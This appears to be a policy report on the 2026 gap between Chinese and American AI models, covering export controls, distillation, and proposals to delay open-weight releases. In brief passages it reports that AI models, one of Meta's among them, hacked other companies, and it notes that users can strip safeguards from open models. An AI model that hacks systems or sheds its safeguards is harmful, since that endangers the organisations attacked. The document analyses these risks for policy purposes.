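Nvidia has stopped shipping these chips. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so that stock has roughly two thirds of the processing power of Huawei's output for the year. The Chinese government is therefore partly responsible for the shortage. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, says Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

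Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips that they rented in Southeast Asia and used remotely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A new American rule could block much of this access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-owned companies more computing than about 750 H100s provide. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

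The rule may fail in practice because it depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers, and smugglers already evade older rules. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies also keep whatever they have already trained, so the rule may have little effect on models released in early 2027.

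### How developers catch up with fewer chips

Matching an existing AI model costs less than being the first to reach its level. A follower knows that the goal is possible, can often see which approach worked, and can skip many of the failed experiments. For example, Lambert describes Chinese labs buying practice environments later at a discount.

Better methods also reduce the computing a model needs. Stanford HAI reports that a small open model, OLMo 3.1 Think, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Matching scores on several benchmarks are weak evidence of equal ability, and a small model may do much worse on long or unfamiliar tasks. Anyone can use such methods once researchers publish them, but American companies have more chips and can train even better models with the same methods.

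Chinese developers may also be using chips more efficiently to serve users. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. These figures are based on the prices developers charge, so they could reflect thin profit margins rather than efficient chip use.

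Distillation is the most disputed way of catching up. A developer sends a hosted model many requests, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers, which scaling01 counts as a form of distillation. Neither method requires the stronger model's weights, so delaying their release doesn't prevent distillation. Restricting access to the hosted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, does much more to limit it.

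Anthropic has reported several times that it traced distillation attempts to Chinese labs. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs. He also alleged, according to the same report, that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under export controls. If he is right about the chips, Kimi K3 is a poor example of what a developer can do without advanced chips.

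The dates limit how much Moonshot could have learned from Fable 5. Because of the June suspension, the public could use it for only about 20 days before Moonshot introduced Kimi K3. That might have been enough to improve the final stage of Kimi K3's training, but hardly enough to account for most of the model's ability. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer.

scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the pace of progress and found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. But scaling01 doesn't consider this good evidence, because the same pattern could come from training for well-known tests, from the general ease of catching up, or from looking only at the two fastest-improving Chinese labs. Lambert thinks people who treat distillation as the main explanation overlook the importance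 of practice environments. He may be right about the past year, but if American labs withheld their best models from the public for longer, distillation would become harder just when followers had more to gain from it.

Chinese chips could eventually make foreign ones less important. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training. Training results so far are mixed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

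American labs may also face limits on computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the world as a whole, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that they can't do so forever. Once they use a large share of the world's chips, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make more. If that slowed progress at the frontier, followers could close some of the gap without getting more chips.

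### Forecasts that have come due

In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept its advantage in computing. The United States did keep that advantage, but by most general measures China did not match its models in 2025. On Epoch AI's index, no open Chinese model reached the level of GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, until Kimi K3 in July 2026.

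McGuire's forecast of chip production was more accurate, although he underestimated Huawei. His middle estimate for 2025 was 400,000 chips and his very aggressive one was 800,000, which is what Epoch AI now estimates Huawei made. Even so, he was right that Huawei would produce no more than about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia's chips are so much more powerful that a twofold error in Huawei's chip count hardly changes the comparison.

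McGuire also warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would help its labs catch up with American models much faster. Those sales never happened, so nobody can test that prediction, but Chinese companies still published Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro without those sales. Four years of export controls have left China with a small share of the world's computing power, but they haven't steadily increased the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones.

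The boldest forecast dates from June 2026, when Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed that the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since summer 2024 and that a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. He used a different index from the same firm, so the test is imperfect, but Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 points, which leaves little doubt that the gap was still open.

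Dborin did not believe the trend line either. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis, he found that the average gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The coding gap had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the gap on most of the other measures had grown moderately. The prediction of zero therefore depended on an index that gave a lot of weight to coding, where open models were catching up fastest. Cloutier and colleagues also call it a mistake to judge the gap over many years with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular period.

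Extrapolating from Mozilla's September figures would be the same mistake. The length of task that open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, open models would draw level after about 11 months, in summer 2027. Developers who are behind may improve faster than the leaders while they are catching up on known skills, but to draw level they would have to keep doing so with fewer chips and less and less to copy.

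Bloomberg Intelligence reported a record-low gap for June 2026, with Chinese models scoring 6% below American ones, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). But a percentage gap like this can shrink simply because a test has become too easy. If one model solves 50% of the tasks and another 40%, the second is 20% behind. If they later solve 95% and 90%, the second is only 5% behind, even though the first model's odds of solving a task have risen from 1.5 times to 2.1 times the second's.

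Kimi K3 turned out to be about three months behind the leading American models on Raschka's measure and nearly five on Epoch AI's. Amid the excitement over Kimi K3 in July, Chow (2026) had written in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

### Forecasts still open

scaling01 made the most precise forecast of when a Chinese model would equal Mythos Preview. The blogger estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index and extended the trends in Chinese models' scores until they reached that number.

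| Trend extended | Expected date | 90% range | Wait after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese models together | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 – 18 June 2027 | 11 months |
| Z.ai's models | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 – 21 April 2027 | 8.8 months |
| Moonshot's models | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 – 22 February 2027 | 8.6 months |

These dates may be too late. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 puts Fable 5 only one point below Mythos Preview. The forecast also started from too low a score for Kimi K3, 155.5 instead of the 157.3 that Epoch AI later published. At its rate of improvement, Moonshot takes about seven weeks to gain that many points. But Epoch AI's index tends to show longer gaps than Artificial Analysis's, so Kimi K3.1 Pro could still fall short of 161.

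scaling01 also shows how much the choice of index matters. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same method has Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models as a group passing American ones late that year. On Epoch AI's index, they never catch up.

CAISI's evidence doesn't clearly show that the gap is widening, although The Decoder read it that way. In May, CAISI wrote only that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months. Two months later, it put GLM-5.2 six months behind. Because frontier progress has sped up, a gap that stays the same in months could look like it is widening on CAISI's chart.

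Lambert expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up". In April 2026 he argued that they would keep pace on coding, where public data is plentiful, but struggle as closed labs moved on to accounting, law and healthcare, where much of the data is private. The figures since then fit his view, but almost any gap that neither closed nor grew sharply would also fit it. A better test would be whether open models take longer to catch up in those professions than in coding.

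*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which China pools 10% of the world's computing in a single national project starting in 2026, which leaves the leading American company only modestly ahead. Chinese companies still appear to be training their models separately. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A national project remains possible, and it could produce one very strong model even while most Chinese developers were short of chips. It is unclear whether the government would let anyone publish that model's weights.

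### Telling a chip shortage from release timing

The measured gap can change a lot even when no one's chip supply does. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap grew from 52 days at launch to 93 days by 3 December simply because time passed.

American companies' release dates have a similar effect. scaling01 suspected in July that Kimi K3 looked so close to the frontier partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models while the legal situation was uncertain. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and GPT-6 Astra followed, which fits that explanation. Measuring the gap from the day a lab first used a model internally would remove some of this distortion. By that method, Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived 253 days after Mythos Preview instead of 211. But few companies publish those dates, and the internal version may differ from the one they release.

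If chip shortages are the main cause, the gap in points should grow over several rounds of releases, even when both sides have just published their best models. It should grow most in skills that require expensive training, such as completing long tasks in unfamiliar settings. Chinese companies' closed models should also fall behind along with their open ones. If release timing is the main cause, the gap should jump when an American lab releases a model it had been holding back and shrink again with the next Chinese release.

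The November rule on rented chips may provide a clearer test. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied heavily on foreign data centres, so they should lose more than a company that trains mainly on chips inside China. If their models trained after February 2027 fall behind that company's, that would be good evidence that chip supply is limiting progress. If they keep up, the companies may have found other chips, or they may need fewer than American officials think.

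## Proposals for delays that bind several developers, and alternatives to delay

A rule that makes every developer wait postpones public access by the full length of the wait, even when nobody has a lead. In the earlier formula, a 30-day wait for everyone moves both *a* and *R* 30 days later, so the earlier of the two also moves 30 days later.

A shared delay works only if it binds the developers who would otherwise publish first, and in late 2026 those were mostly Chinese. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights for another 30 days, until 4 December, public access to that level of general ability would have been postponed by about as long, since no other open model had matched Kimi's score on Raschka's index by 3 December. If every American developer had waited but Moonshot hadn't, the public would have gained access on the same date as it did.

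| Proposal | What it would change | Hold over a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| American standards body | Length of the delay for every developer it reaches | Access to the American market |
| Tiered release | Length of the delay, separately for each group of users | None, unless it adopts the standard |
| US–China agreement | The date on which Chinese rivals publish | China's own export rules |
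| White House review | Use of the time | None |
| EU AI Act | Possibly the length of the delay | Access to the European market |
| Limits on using Chinese models | Mainly the cost of a delay | Sales in the United States |
| Early access for defenders | Use of the time | None needed |
| Money for American open models | The cost of a delay, and perhaps the date rivals publish | None needed |
| Permanent closure | Length of the delay, without limit | None |

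### A standards body for the strongest models

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes an American body to test the strongest models before release. His example is FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biology and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

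Hassabis says the rules could apply to models from any country, open or closed. The American market gives the body some influence over Moonshot, whose licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate an agreement with the company. Moonshot already waits 11 or 12 days between selling access to a model and publishing its weights, so a 30-day review that began when sales did would add less than three weeks. But if Moonshot decided that American hosts weren't worth the wait, it could still publish the weights, and anyone could download them.

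The plan could also miss the open models that matter most. Hassabis would regularly raise the benchmark scores that define a frontier model and exempt models that score lower. Open models usually reach a dangerous skill months after closed ones. If the thresholds rose in the meantime, the open model that first gave the public that skill might escape review. Toner distinguishes policies that track the frontier from policies that track a fixed level of capability, and argues that misuse depends on the fixed level. The body could close this gap by keeping a permanent threshold for each dangerous skill.

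Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that the standard for approving open models might be prohibitively high, because users can remove the safeguards that help justify approving a closed model. American companies would then stop publishing strong models while Chinese companies continued. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop tests that assume the safeguards will fail, before an emergency pushes officials into a ban. OpenAI ran such a test when it retrained gpt-oss to be dangerous, and it still published the original model, so a demanding review need not rule out every release.

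Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of the year. He warned that within 18 months open models might have today's hacking skills and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a stronger agency, similar to America's aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models. Clark sees an industry consensus forming around outside testing. All three work for companies that sell closed models and would benefit if testing discouraged open ones. That is a good reason to give open-source developers seats on the board, as Hassabis proposes.

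### Opening a model to some users first

Özcan and colleagues would set different terms for different users. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded an agreed safety threshold but was valuable for science, the developer would let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment for experimenting without copying the weights. The delay *d* would be close to zero for vetted researchers and much longer, perhaps endless, for the public. Researchers would lose less than if the developer withheld the weights from everyone.

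A single leak would end the protection that vetted downloads provide, as happened with the first Llama. A leaked model becomes available to everyone, so the harm isn't confined to one person, as it is when a patient's medical record leaks. Sandboxes largely avoid this risk, so they suit the most dangerous models better than vetted downloads do.

Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to set the thresholds together so that standards match across borders. The thresholds could be based on the UK institute's "safety case" method, which requires a developer to make precise claims about a model's safety and support them with evidence and argument. No institute could make a foreign developer take part, and a company that ignored the standard would still determine *R*. But a shared threshold would give willing companies a more definite standard than a private test like Moonshot's.

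### An agreement with China

A deal between governments could apply to Chinese developers directly. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries also planned a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Such a channel might help after an open model had caused damage, but it is far less than a joint rule on when companies may publish weights.

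Such a rule would be unusually easy to monitor because companies publish weights openly, whereas a government can train a model in secret. The Chinese government could enforce a waiting period through its draft export licences, which already cover open weights. The main obstacle is that it promotes open models and would probably want something in return for delaying them. A company in a third country, such as France's Mistral, could also publish first if its models became good enough.

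### What American and European reviews cover

The review framework that the White House showed to companies on 4 August 2026 excludes open models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. A company that takes part gives the government 30 days of access to the model before release, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses the model. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

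Officials told companies at the same meeting that they might add open models later, Mitchell (2026) wrote in *SCOOP*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026) listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*.

The review can delay a closed model's launch by up to a month without changing when anyone publishes weights. It lets officials learn about a new skill earlier and start preparing before open models catch up. But it puts a cooperative company's hosted model through a month of review even though the company could switch the model off, and it doesn't cover open weights, which the company could never recall.

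Critics object that the exemption favours China. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, expects the exemption to boost Chinese open-source companies. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) describes a similar worry about June's export controls on Anthropic's models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, replies that a voluntary process was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3, and that officials are handling access to Chinese models separately.

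Secrecy is also unfair. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the rules published. Keeping the exact hacking tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train for them, but that doesn't justify hiding which models the process covers.

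European law covers open models, including foreign ones that companies offer in the EU. The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models only from preparing technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build on the model. Models that pose systemic risk do not get this exemption. Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to The Next Web.

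None of these duties sets a waiting period, but they could delay a release if a developer left the work until the end. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice also encourages developers of open models to do more of their safety work before release, because misuse is so difficult to monitor afterwards. Meta declined to sign the code. A Chinese company with few European customers has even less reason to follow it, and Europeans could still download its weights from elsewhere.

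### Discouraging the use of Chinese models

By late November 2026, the US government had not banned American companies from using Chinese open models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that officials were considering a rule requiring companies to disclose such use on their websites. The rule would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. Airbnb replied that it runs the few Chinese models it uses through approved American providers, which keep its data protected. In October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) had described a similar approach that combined bans on government purchases with support for American competitors.

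The administration has also considered harsher measures, such as making American hosts liable for security breaches caused by Chinese models, or putting the models' developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to foreign companies. Listing them would probably do little to stop publication. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Z.ai is already on the list, and the company still published GLM-5.3.

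An American ban also wouldn't keep the models from criminals abroad. The committee, citing public reports, describes an attacker who used a Chinese hacking tool, running on a DeepSeek model, to break into several of South Korea's largest banks over a few days in autumn 2026. A hosting ban could make access harder for people who can't run a large model themselves, though they could turn to a foreign host.

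A ban would do more to limit how many users Western developers lose by delaying releases. If American companies couldn't use Kimi, fewer of them would switch to it while they waited for Meta's or Amazon's weights. But those companies would have to use a weaker open model or pay for a closed one.

Making distillation harder could push *R* later without affecting anyone's use of existing open models. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced a feature in October that stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. This might slow a rival's next model, but it would also stop some developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons.

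### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg rejects restrictions on distillation altogether. In an August 2026 essay, he defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He wants the US government to loosen rules on data and distillation so that American open models can compete. If it did, Meta and every other developer could catch up with closed models faster, and each leader's head start would shrink.

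His essay also proposes a way to prepare without delaying releases. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, governments would get early access to the strongest models, along with engineers to find and patch security flaws. This would work best if access began well before launch. Officials would have no power to postpone publication, so if they found a serious danger a week before launch, they would have only a week to respond. Meta could have avoided this problem with Muse Spark 1.2 by giving officials access during its 71-day release lag.

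A new independent committee of Meta's board will approve the company's safety criteria for releases and audit whether it follows them, according to the newsletter Sources. The committee could lengthen a delay if it found that a model did not meet the criteria. Outsiders may doubt its independence, however, because its members sit on the board of a company in which Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Publishing the criteria and audits would help by letting other researchers check the committee's reasoning.

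Critics disagree about the essay's main claim, that the biggest danger is a few institutions controlling advanced AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and called for governments to pause advanced development. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open models but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

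### Early access for defenders

Governments and companies can also strengthen their defences without trying to influence release dates. AISI warned in July that defenders had only "a short window" before current frontier hacking skills might become available without the same safeguards. That month the White House launched a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software flaws, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CNBC's sources also said the government had started deciding which organisations get early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. A White House official denied that it approves companies' releases.

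Toner suggests measures that don't require Chinese cooperation. Besides better models for defenders, she wants companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers, and governments to plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack.

The best argument against relying on this approach is that defenders are slow, as Project Glasswing's backlog showed. Paying people to review and repair the flaws would probably help more than another month of secrecy. On biology, Leicht and Phillips-Robins think governments must start before anyone builds the dangerous model.

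### Paying for American open models

Public or private funding could support developers that release open models and don't depend on selling access. Lambert's ATOM Project, a campaign launched in 2025, calls for an American laboratory devoted to open models, with more than 10,000 leading AI chips. The House Homeland Security Committee's first recommendation is also to build an American alternative. The White House's priorities are less clear. Its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security omits open-weight AI, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

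With a good American open model already available, a company like Meta could hold back a risky one without sending its users to Qwen or Kimi. But a funded laboratory might itself build a model with a dangerous skill before Moonshot did. If it published that model at once, it would move *R* earlier and shorten the protection that other developers' delays could provide. Its funders could reduce this risk by requiring it to test each model against the best existing open model and hold back any that was clearly more dangerous.

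The money may still be needed even though Meta, Amazon and Reflection AI all published open models in autumn 2026. Their plans may change, as Meta's did twice that year. Lane similarly says open-source AI needs support beyond corporate interests.

### Keeping some skills closed for good

Some people think nobody should ever publish certain capabilities, even if a rival does. Papadatos takes this view of dangerous capabilities in general. In a paper that Toner criticises, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, propose trying to keep misusable models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any form of open release. They accept that withholding these models would leave most of the world without them, but think it might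 still be the safest choice.

Under the formula, a developer that never releases its weights protects the public no longer than one that waits until a rival publishes an equal model, because both postpone access by *R* − *a*. Permanent refusal protects the public for longer if all the leading developers agree to it, because *R* then depends on how soon a weaker developer can reach the same level. Toner argues in response that falling costs keep shortening that time. She writes that export controls may limit who can build enormous computing clusters, but they can't stop someone from running a capable model on eight chips in a basement.

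Her argument is strong for hacking, where open models have caught up within months, but weaker for biology, where the gap is still largely unmeasured. If a developer ends its delay when a rival seems to have caught up, the rival might not have matched the skill that prompted the delay, and the developer couldn't take the weights back. Keeping the weights closed avoids that mistake, and the developer could still offer the skill to vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, through a monitored service.
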